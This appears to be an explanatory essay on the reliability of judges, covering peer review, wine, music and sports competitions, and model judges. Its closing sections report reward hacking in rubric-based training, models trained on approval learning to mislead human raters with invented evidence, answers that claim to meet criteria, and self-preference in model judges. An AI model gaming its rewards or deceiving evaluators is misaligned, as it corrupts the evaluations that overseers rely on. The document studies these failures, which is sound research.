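Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers weight rigour, originality and significance differently when they must give one overall score. They recommend scoring each criterion separately and letting the programme committee decide how to combine the scores.

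*Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?* (Thelwall and Hołyst, 2023) examined a physics journal that asks reviewers to score each of these criteria separately. The study used theoretical papers because an expert can often follow the whole argument. The intraclass correlations between two reviewers were 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour. Reviewers agreed on each criterion only about as well as reviewers elsewhere agree on a whole paper. If they disagreed mainly because they weighted the criteria differently, they would have agreed closely on each criterion and differed on the total.

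Most of these differences were small, with 86% of scores matching or differing by one point on a six-point scale. Thelwall and Hołyst think the main cause is that reviewers lack a common reference point for what each score means. Pier and colleagues found something similar. According to Hamilton, their reviewers were individually consistent but converted the number of weaknesses they saw into scores differently.

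Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers differed mainly in their reactions to particular applications. They estimate that a funder who adjusted each reviewer's scores for strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Specialists may notice more debatable points, or funders may send them the hardest applications.

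Reviewers do sometimes miss things. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of papers with split decisions to read the other committee's reviews. Some found that the other committee had caught a problem that theirs had overlooked, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work. Others had a real disagreement about how valuable the contribution was. In the multiple-choice answers:

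| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper was borderline and could have gone either way | 48% |
| I stand by our committee's decision | 45% |
| The other committee was right | 7% |

If oversights had caused most of the split decisions, more people should have changed their minds once they saw what they had missed. But people are slow to admit mistakes, and the survey received responses on only 99 of the 203 papers.

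The best evidence that experts have different standards is a survey, also reported by Beygelzimer and colleagues, in which co-authors ranked the papers they had written together. They disagreed about which of two papers was better roughly a third of the time, compared with half the time for random rankings. Co-authors know their papers far better than any reviewer does, so careless reading can't explain much of this disagreement. But some may have thought the two papers were about equally good and chosen almost arbitrarily.

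Peer review therefore suggests that experts share one standard on some questions but not on others. A reviewer who misses an error in a proof has made a mistake, which another reviewer might catch. When two reviewers both understand a paper but disagree about whether it matters, a larger panel can measure how opinion divides, but being outnumbered doesn't make either of them wrong. Some of the variation in scores may come from neither mistakes nor different standards, since a reviewer might score the same paper differently on another day.

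Reviewers may also agree most on what is easiest to count. In Forscher and colleagues' study, they agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count publications and past grants. They agreed least about significance, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5.

### Do reviewers' scores predict citations?

Committees that agree can still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence looked up seven years later how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate.

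| Papers | Measure | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Overall quality score | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Reviewers' prediction of impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Reviewers' confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected that they could trace | Overall quality score | 0.22 |

The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They suggest that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then found easier to use.

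Restricted range again explains part of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers. Suppose quality scores correlated at 0.30 with citations across all submissions, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score. The correlation would be 0.22 among the rejected papers, as observed, but about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below that. Reviewers may have been worse at ranking good papers, but the evidence for this is modest.

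Citations are also a questionable standard. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations miss a paper's influence on industry, public policy and public understanding. Erosheva and colleagues report objections that citations fail to track novelty, rigour and scientific potential. A careful paper showing that an approach doesn't work may get few citations, while a flawed one may get hundreds from people correcting it. Acceptance at a famous conference can also attract citations by itself. The review form had a separate question about impact because predicting citations was not the reviewers' main task.

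*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reaches a similarly discouraging result for grants, using a different measure of success. Such studies can only follow funded projects, so they too compare good proposals with one another.

### How often would a mediocre paper get through?

An author whose paper is rejected by one conference can send it to another. The NeurIPS results let us estimate how often resubmission succeeds. The estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that each committee accepts the top 22.7%, and that the average scores of two committees correlate at 0.586, as the final scores did in 2021. "Merit" here means the panel consensus.

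| Paper's merit among submissions | Accepted on one try | Within three tries | Within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 25% | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| Better than 50% | 12% | 32% | 48% |
| Better than 75% | 36% | 74% | 89% |
| Better than 90% | 64% | 95% | 99% |

An average paper, which a committee that made no errors would always reject, has nearly an even chance of being accepted within five submissions. The table assumes that the author never improves the paper, that every conference is equally selective, and that new reviewers don't know about the earlier rejections. Revising the paper would raise its chances.

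Resubmission also corrects mistakes. A paper better than 90% of the competition has a 36% chance of rejection at its first conference but only a 5% chance of three rejections in a row. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 were published elsewhere, including at several of the field's leading conferences.

### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

If a developer announces that a paper written by its AI system has passed peer review, readers need to know how many papers the system submitted. Under the table's assumptions, a system that submits three average papers has a 32% chance of at least one acceptance. With 20 papers, the chance is 93%.

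Acceptance is better evidence when the developer names a single paper beforehand. A committee is about five times as likely to accept a paper better than 90% of submissions as an average one. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the paper is that good, rather than average, by about five, which is useful but far from conclusive.

An acceptance rate over many papers would establish more. If committees accepted 23 of 100 AI-written papers, the system's long-run rate would probably be between 16% and 32%, in line with human authors at NeurIPS. Reviewers would then like its papers about as much as human-written ones. But its papers could still contain more errors if they were clearly written and their errors were the kind reviewers often miss.

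Agreeing with human reviewers as well as they agree with one another is a low bar for an AI reviewer. If a single review has a reliability of 0.3, any feature of a paper that correlates with the panel consensus at √0.3, or about 0.55, will match individual reviewers' scores as well as those scores match one another. Clarity of writing might be such a feature.

An AI reviewer could also make the same mistake at every conference. If every conference used one that was as accurate as a NeurIPS committee but always gave the same paper the same verdict, the 36% of excellent papers it wrongly rejected at the first conference would also be rejected at the second and third. Independent human committees would reject only 5% of excellent papers all three times. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers must make errors, variation can be better than consistency, because it stops the system from always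 rejecting one type of paper.

Many reviewers already use AI. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. If two committees relied on the same model, their rate of disagreement could fall below 23% without their decisions improving.

A conference could test AI assistance by giving an AI reviewer to some pairs of committees and not to others. To detect a fall in disagreement from 23% to 20% with 80% power, it would need about 2,900 duplicated papers in each group. The total would be more than six times the number NeurIPS used in 2021. The organisers would learn whether AI made the committees more consistent, but not whether it helped them choose better papers.

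## Are judges consistent with themselves? Evidence from competition panels

Reviewers in the NeurIPS experiments read each paper once, so the results can't show how often a reviewer would reach the same verdict on a second reading. Suppose scientist A gives a proposal 8 and scientist B gives it 4. Months later, when both have forgotten the proposal, they reread it and score it again.

| | A's scores | B's scores | Likely explanation |
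|---|---|---|---|
| Both repeat themselves | 8, then 8 | 4, then 4 | a lasting difference in taste or standards |
| Neither does | 8, then 4 | 4, then 8 | inconsistency |

The two rows look the same after one reading. To tell them apart, an evaluator must give the same judge the same item twice without saying so, because a judge who knows may repeat the first score to look reliable. This is easy with wine but difficult with research papers, because reviewers tend to remember them.

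### Hidden repeats in a wine competition

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports tests of judges' consistency conducted each year from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 expert judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a flight (a set of wines served together) of 30, which included triplicate samples poured from the same bottle.

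About 10% of the judges gave identical samples scores that fell within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

Requiring a judge to place all three samples of a wine in the same medal group is a strict test of consistency. If the judge thinks the wine is exactly on the border between silver and gold, small random variations in scoring make either medal equally likely for each sample, and all three get the same medal only a quarter of the time. But borderline wines can't explain scores that run from bronze to gold, because those scores span the whole silver range.

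*How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009) compares judges' scores with their own repeat scores using Cohen's weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Hodgson suggests a judge should reach 0.7 to count as an expert. Fewer than 30% of the judges in this competition and in a similar study by Gawel and Godden would qualify. The 0.7 threshold is a convention, like the other labels for kappa, and more judges would qualify under a lower one.

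The tests measure how judges perform in a competition, and the same judges may do better with three wines and an hour. Defenders of the competitions can point out that 30 wines are a lot for one person to assess. A judge's palate may tire, and a dry wine may taste sour after a sweet one. But a shopper looking at a medal cares how judges perform in the competition, because that is where the medal was awarded.

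They can also reply that competitions use panels for this reason. If a judge's repeat scores correlate at 0.4 and all judges have the same taste, the average of four judges' scores has a reliability of 0.73 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A gold medal at one competition should then help predict a gold medal at another.

### Gold medals at 13 competitions

Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, found little agreement among competitions about which wines deserved gold medals. Of more than 4,000 wines, 2,440 were entered in more than three competitions, and 47% of these won at least one gold medal. But 84% of those gold medallists received no award at another competition. The number of gold medals per wine suggested that winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning it at another.

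The 84% figure is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because a wine that wins gold at one of four competitions has three other chances to get no award. Even if good wines had only a 30% chance of getting no award at each competition, 66% of them would miss out at least once in three. The independence of the gold medals is stronger evidence, but producers probably enter their better wines, and a narrow range of quality lowers agreement, as it did in the study of 25 successful NIH applications.

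The comparison also can't separate inconsistency from differences in taste. If one competition's judges like oaky wines and another's don't, both panels could be consistent and still give their gold medals to different wines. Only the hidden repeats show that much of the problem is inconsistency in individual judges.

Wine experts do better outside competitions. *An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus* compared ratings of 853 wines in prominent American wine publications and found moderately high correlations between most pairs of publications. Unless two critics share the same errors, the correlation between their ratings can't be higher than the average correlation between each critic's own repeated ratings of the same wines. These critics must therefore be fairly consistent. Consensus was unrelated to whether a publication's critics tasted blind, which suggests they didn't agree just because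 they knew a wine's producer or price.

### Playing first in a piano competition

A concert jury rarely hears the same performance twice, but a random running order allows a similar test of its consistency. If organisers draw the order by lot, pianists who play early should be as good on average as those who play late, so a difference in their average ranks must come from something other than talent.

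*Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours) applied this idea to the Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium. *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) describes the data, which cover 132 finalists in eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. Twelve finalists play in each competition, two per evening over six evenings. Each has one week to learn a concerto that was written for the competition and is also new to the jury.

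Pianists who played on the opening evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to rank near the top. Ginsburgh and van Ours think the judges needed time to get used to the new concerto, so they became less severe as the competition went on, and were less severe with the second pianist each evening than with the first.

The ranks mattered for the pianists' careers. Higher-ranked finalists later appeared in more record catalogues and earned better ratings from critics, but they may simply have been better pianists. To separate the effect of rank from that of talent, the researchers used only the part of each pianist's rank predicted by running order and gender. By this estimate, finishing one place higher added 2.35 points to a pianist's rating from critics, on a scale from 0 to 48.

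Using gender makes the estimate less reliable. Women ranked lower on average in the finals, and if they also had fewer opportunities than men of the same rank, the method would wrongly attribute that disadvantage to their lower ranks. The order effect shows that luck influenced the ranks, but talent may have influenced them much more, so Ginsburgh goes too far in concluding that the competition does not rank pianists by talent. Since 1993 the competition has ranked only the top six, which at least avoids fine distinctions among the other finalists.

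Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, found a similar pattern at New Wave, a contest for young pop singers where 10 to 15 judges hold up their scores straight after each song. From 2005 to 2016, the last singer could expect to finish about 19 percentile points higher than the first, or nearly three places in a contest of 16. Running order explained only 3.5% of the variation in ranks. The effect was just as large on the second and third days, when the judges had already heard the contestants, so unfamiliarity with the performers can't be the whole explanation.

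At the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012, juries ranked all the songs together instead of scoring them one by one. The order effect among jurors was somewhat smaller there and could have been due to chance. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya also suggest that later contestants may really perform better, because they have watched their rivals and try harder.

Adding more judges to the panel would not remove an order effect, because all the judges hear the contestants in the same order and averaging their scores keeps any drift they share. An evaluator grading written work can give each judge the items in a different random order. The drift then affects different items for different judges, so averaging reduces it.

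### Judges who favour their compatriots

A judge may be consistent and still unfair. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) cites studies in which judges gave higher scores to athletes from their own country in ski jumping, gymnastics, diving, figure skating and dressage. It also cites evidence that grant applicants do better when they share an affiliation with a panel member.

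Figure skating judges appear to have traded votes and scored in national blocs, whereas ski jumping judges tended to offset a colleague's bias. After a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union replaced its old marks with a system that adds up points for each part of a performance, much as a rubric does.

Under the new system, one judge's scores can still decide a gold medal. At the 2026 Olympics, according to AP, the French ice dance judge put the French couple nearly eight points ahead of the Americans in the free dance. Without that judge's scores, the Americans would have won. The union said that a range of scores is normal and that it had full confidence in the judging. The margin could reflect favouritism, a sincere liking for the couple's style or an unusual evening. To find out which, an investigator would have to compare the judge's scores with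 those of colleagues over many events, for both French and foreign skaters.

Krumer and colleagues did this for freeski halfpipe, in which athletes perform tricks on skis and each judge scores every run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the organisers took a simple average of five judges' scores. Since then, they have usually used six judges and discarded the highest and lowest scores, which is called trimming. The study covers 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs.

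| Extra points from a compatriot judge, compared with the rest of the panel | Before trimming | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.43 | −0.10 |
| Women | +0.58 | +0.21 |

These are simple averages. When Krumer and colleagues controlled for differences between judges and between runs, favouritism was statistically significant before the change and generally insignificant afterwards. Even before the change, it was small compared with the average difference of 2.40 points between two judges' scores for the same run.

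Trimming the highest and lowest scores limits the effect of a biased score but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose six judges honestly give a run 80, 82, 84, 86, 88 and 90. The trimmed average is 85. If the judge who gave 84 raises it to 99 for a compatriot, the organisers discard the 99, but the 90 now counts, and the average rises to 86.5. Without trimming, it would have risen to 87.5.

In freeski, the judges' own scores also changed. Krumer and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation may be the reason, because the official results publicly mark every discarded score. Other possible causes are that the panels grew, that only 12 of the 55 judges worked in both periods, and that an automatic alert began flagging outlying scores soon after trimming started. The scores for each run did not move closer together after the alert was introduced, which counts against the alert as the cause.

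Evaluators can trim the scores of model judges too, but they can't count on reputation to make those judges more honest. Trimming also discards sincere minority views. Trimming the scores of the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies would leave only the middle score, and psychiatrist C's insistence on disclaimers would almost disappear from the results.

### Dividing up the variation in scores

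Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing, measures how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. In a simple version,

score = panel consensus + severity + stable preference + occasion noise.

Severity is how far a judge's scores are generally above or below the panel's. A stable preference is how much more or less a judge likes a particular item than the consensus and the judge's severity would predict. Favouring a compatriot is a stable preference, because the judge would do it again. Occasion noise is whatever changes when the same judge scores the same item again.

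Suppose judges A and B each score two proposals twice.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8, 6 | 7, 7 | 7 |
| Judge B | 6, 8 | 3, 3 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

A's average is one point above the overall average of 6, and B's is one point below. If severity were their only difference, A would average 8 and 6 on the two proposals, and B would average 6 and 4. Their actual averages are 7 and 7 for A, and 7 and 3 for B. A rates proposal 2 one point higher than expected, and B rates it one point lower. The changes between readings, such as A's 8 and 6 for proposal 1, are noise. A real study would need far more scores to give dependable estimates.

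When each judge reads a work only once, a judge's preference can't be distinguished from noise. This is why Cortes and Lawrence couldn't say how much of a NeurIPS reviewer's particular opinion of a paper would have stayed the same on a second reading.

Suppose the consensus accounts for 45% of the variation, severity for 10%, stable preferences for 25% and noise for 20%. Each reliability below is the share of the variation in the final score that comes from the consensus, assuming different proposals go to different judges.

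| Scoring method | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One judge, one reading | 0.45 |
| One judge, average of four readings | 0.53 |
| One judge, adjusted for severity, one reading | 0.50 |
| One judge, adjusted for severity, unlimited readings | 0.64 |
| Four judges, one reading each | 0.77 |
| Four judges, adjusted for severity, one reading each | 0.80 |

Four judges who each read a proposal once do better than one judge who reads it any number of times. Rereading removes only that judge's noise, while a larger panel also averages out differences in severity and individual preferences.

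An evaluator can correct for a judge's severity more easily by calibration, which here means subtracting the judge's average score from each of their scores. This works only if the judges scored comparable items. Otherwise, a judge who happened to receive weak proposals will look harsh. Even then, the benefit may be small, as Hesselberg and colleagues estimated for the Norwegian funders.

Some competitions use a cruder correction. The Chopin Competition (2025) limits how far a juror's score can be from the average of all the jurors, to 3 points in the first stage and 2 points later. If the average is 20 and a juror gives 14 in the first stage, the score becomes 17, which halves its distance from the average even if the juror sincerely disliked the pianist that much. The rule doesn't correct a juror who is always one point too harsh. It protects contestants from extreme scores, but it is not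 calibration in the sense above.

Even when judges have stable preferences, a panel's average score depends on who is on it. Suppose theorists would give a proposal 9 and experimentalists would give it 5. A large panel with equal numbers of each would average 7, and one with three theorists to every experimentalist would average 8. Both averages can be extremely reliable. Collecting more ratings will not show which mix of judges is right, so the evaluator has to decide whose preferences should count and report that decision.

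An evaluator can use hidden repeats to decide which of these problems to spend money on. If each psychiatrist had unknowingly rated 30 of the 360 chatbot replies twice, adding about 8% to the work, Jafari and colleagues could have seen how much of the disagreement came from lasting clinical views.

### Repeating a model judge's verdicts

A model judge can score the same answer a thousand times with no fatigue or memory of earlier scores. But exact repetition may be too easy a test, because developers can set a model to choose its most probable output every time, and it will then usually return the same verdict on the same text. A program that always picked whichever answer came first would also give the same verdict each time.

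A better test changes something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers or the wording of the instructions. Suppose a new model and an old one are equally good, and a model judge compares their answers to 100 questions. Each model gives the clearly better answer to 35 questions. The answers to the other 30 are close, and the judge always picks the one it reads first.

| Order of the answers | New model wins | Old model wins |
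|---|---|---|
| New model first | 65 | 35 |
| Old model first | 35 | 65 |
| Average of both orders | 50 | 50 |

The judge repeats its verdict on 70 of the 100 pairs when the order changes. An evaluator who always put the new model first would report a large improvement that didn't exist. Running every pair in both orders removes this error, and counting the reversed verdicts shows for how many pairs the judge couldn't tell the two outputs apart. Order matters more when the two models are closer in quality, because more pairs are then close.

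The wording of the instructions changes models' verdicts. In Omar and colleagues' test of whether models can replace human raters, models passed more often when each used its best prompt, so their ratings must have varied with the prompt. An evaluator who reports results from one prompt should therefore check that a reasonable paraphrase gives similar results.

Averaging a model judge's judgments over different orders and prompts reduces noise but doesn't remove stable preferences, such as favoring text in its own style. Running one model a thousand times is like having one human judge do a thousand readings, which in the earlier example could not raise reliability above 0.64. If different models share preferences, as Kohli's nine model judges shared errors, adding more models helps less than adding people would.

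## Does training on judges' approval improve the work or only the ratings?

A judge's preferences matter more when a developer trains a model on its scores. If the judge favours long answers, training makes long answers more common, and the judge then scores them highly. Those scores are no longer an independent test, because the developer has trained the model to raise them.

### How training works without a checker

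Developers who can't check outputs against a right answer usually work in three steps:

1. *Collect judgements.* People say which of two outputs they prefer, or write a rubric for each request.
2. *Build an automatic judge.* People can't score outputs fast enough for training. The developer therefore trains a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, or prompts a language model to apply the rubric.
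3. *Reward high scores.* The model in training writes several outputs for each request, and the judge's scores serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They started with pairs of responses to the same request, one better and one worse, and kept about 10,000 of the clearest pairs about writing. They used these to train a judge that sets criteria for the request, criticises two responses and scores each from 0 to 10. To train the writing model, they had it produce a group of responses to each request and picked one at random as a reference. Responses that the judge scored above the reference earned +1, and the others earned −1.

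For comparison, they trained the same starting model with a conventional reward model, which gives each response a single score.

| Model | WritingBench, a public benchmark | Jia and colleagues' own test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained with single scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained with paired comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model trained with single scores began to produce gibberish, but it had the highest WritingBench score of any model in the study. Its responses were 45% longer than Writing-Zero's and contained seven times as much needless explanation and praise of its own work.

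The single-score judge had been more accurate on existing creative texts, picking the preferred text in 64.7% of pairs, against 57.5% for the judge that compared pairs. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses therefore may not show how well it handles the strange ones that training can produce. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not be the only reason for the difference.

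Jia and colleagues then applied their method to a model that could already write well, and asked people to compare the old and new versions on 166 requests. People preferred the new version 47 times and the old one 13 times, with 106 ties. This is good evidence that the training improved the writing, at least as readers judged it. Against a version trained with single scores, the new model won 28 to 18 with 120 ties, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

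### Why scores can rise faster than quality

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random error. Suppose there is no random error, and quality and bias are unrelated and vary equally among a model's drafts. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, quality and bias rise by the same amount on average, so only half of the increase in score comes from better work.

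Training repeats this selection many times, and the share of the gain that reflects better work can shrink. Making a story longer is easier than making it better, so later gains may come mostly from bias toward length. If the padding also makes the story worse, quality falls while the score rises, which researchers call reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that beyond a certain point, more training against a reward model lowered the score from a second reward model that served as the standard.

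### Transfer between checkable and judged tasks

If a judge rewarded only superficial features, training on its scores should not help a model solve mathematics problems. *Where and What to Reward* tested this by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. The copies differed in their prompts, which were mathematics problems, questions from many subjects or open-ended chat requests, and in their reward, which came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model that never saw the right answers.

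| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

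The first three tests have right answers. MATH500 and the harder AIME cover mathematics, and HumanEval covers programming. The last two test open-ended responses by having a language model compare each one with a response from another model.

Chat training produced 93% of mathematics training's gain on MATH500, 98% on HumanEval and 61% on AIME. Mathematics training with checked answers transferred less well to chat, producing 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. More checkable data might not close that gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

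The mathematics results are strong evidence that training on a judge's approval can improve the work itself. Chat training cut reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% to 20.0% of problems, so the model learned more than how to format its answers. The researchers suggest that the reward model may recognise sound reasoning. But the trained model may already have had much of this ability. Just 1,000 chat prompts produced the whole programming gain, which suggests that training mostly drew out existing skill. The results therefore don't show that chat training could replace mathematics training for a leading model.

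The evidence on conversation is weaker because only model judges, not people, rated the conversations. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, chat training's lead over mathematics training fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The ranking did not change, and part of the drop occurred because Gemini gave every model lower scores.

In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied questions that have a reference answer but no simple rule for recognising a correct answer that is worded differently. They rewarded reasoning that raised the model's own probability of giving the reference answer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on questions outside mathematics raised its MATH-500 score from 63.0 to 78.0, compared with 76.5 for a version rewarded by a rule-based checker. Training can therefore improve mathematical performance without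 a mathematics checker or a judge's approval.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that approval and quality can diverge. The researchers trained models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer. People who did not know the right answers then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The researchers did know the right answers, so they could check the judgments.

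| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | model of raters' verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | model of public votes on chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training on raters' approval barely improved correctness. Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. After training, the question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones passed raters' own tests more often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from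 the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small and are now old, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. The programming experiment also used automatic tests as the reward instead of human approval. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. An incomplete automatic check can therefore cause the same problem as an easily impressed judge.

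### Satisfying the rubric

Developers have since turned to rubrics, which are harder to satisfy with a confident tone alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways training on rubrics can go wrong: the grader may misapply the criteria, or the criteria may be incomplete.

One study trained a model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then rechecked the grades. In the medical run with the weak grader, all three rejected 39% of the criteria newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common grading error was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

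The strong grader did not make up for gaps in the criteria. The three leading models chose the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

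The judges without a rubric were also language models, and they may dislike long answers more than patients do. If so, the study overstates the harm. But the drop in factual correctness would be a serious problem in medical advice of any length.

HealthBench, which was not used in training, detected only one of the two problems. Under the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. Under the strong grader, the score kept rising even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. HealthBench probably missed this problem because it, too, gives most of its weight (about 76%) to rewarding responses for what they include. An outside test can miss a fault if it rewards the same behaviour as the training did.

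Models can also gain points just by claiming to meet the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that judges could give high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct. It regraded the responses with a stricter judge that had to find supporting text for each criterion about content.

### Public votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can submit a request, read two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. It ranks models by these votes, which developers can also use as training data.

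Voters respond to style as well as content. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added response length, headings, bold text and lists to the statistical model that turns votes into scores. Length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone. Adjusting for style, like HealthBench's length adjustment, can penalise answers that are long for a good reason, such as explaining their reasoning.

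Votes are also a poor guide to factual accuracy. In July 2026 Arena reported that AI agents had searched the web to check over two million factual claims from responses on its site. Models that won more votes were only slightly more accurate. Voters increasingly preferred the newer models from nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models became steadily more accurate. Votes still have some value, because a model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer, which helps nobody. Arena now offers a ranking that combines votes and accuracy, with accuracy weighted at 25% by default.

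In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that some companies could distort the ranking by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, so a company could gain from luck alone.

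Arena replied that the difference between the copies was within the margin of error, and that any developer could test several versions. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. Eleven points would raise an even chance of winning to 51.6%. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in their simulations, but those gains depended on how much they assumed the versions differed.

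Arena's reply on luck is convincing, but fresh votes will not remove an advantage that comes from a style voters like. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also objects that letting companies test many versions and publish one encourages them to game the ranking. Arena responds that the tests help companies find their best models, but that depends on how well votes reflect quality.

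Singh and colleagues also trained models on Arena data. When the share of this data in the training mix rose from 0% to 70%, a model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a model judge and no human votes. The MMLU result shows that the gain was narrow, but the model's answers may still have improved, since a model can get better at answering users' requests without learning new facts.

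### Model judges and their own text

Model judges may favour text like their own. In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. For example, if people chose a model's response in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose it in 68%. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models could often recognise their own text, and that those better at recognising it favoured it more.

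A model that prefers its own work isn't necessarily biased, because the work may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, note that earlier studies mostly used subjective tasks, which can't settle whether the preference is justified. A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose other models' wrong answers. Only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no such bias in four models that revised text to follow checkable instructions.

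The bias therefore seems real but smaller than the early studies suggested, and perhaps weakest where a judge can check the work. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour models trained on text from a model related to the judge. A developer who uses the same family of models to write training examples and to judge the results could therefore see scores rise for that reason alone.

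### The case for training on approval

Approval can be useful even when it is imperfect. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the program passed every test. Selecting outputs that people approve of will therefore usually select better ones, at least until training has exhausted the easy improvements. If developers have a separate test that shows when quality starts to fall, they can stop training before that point.

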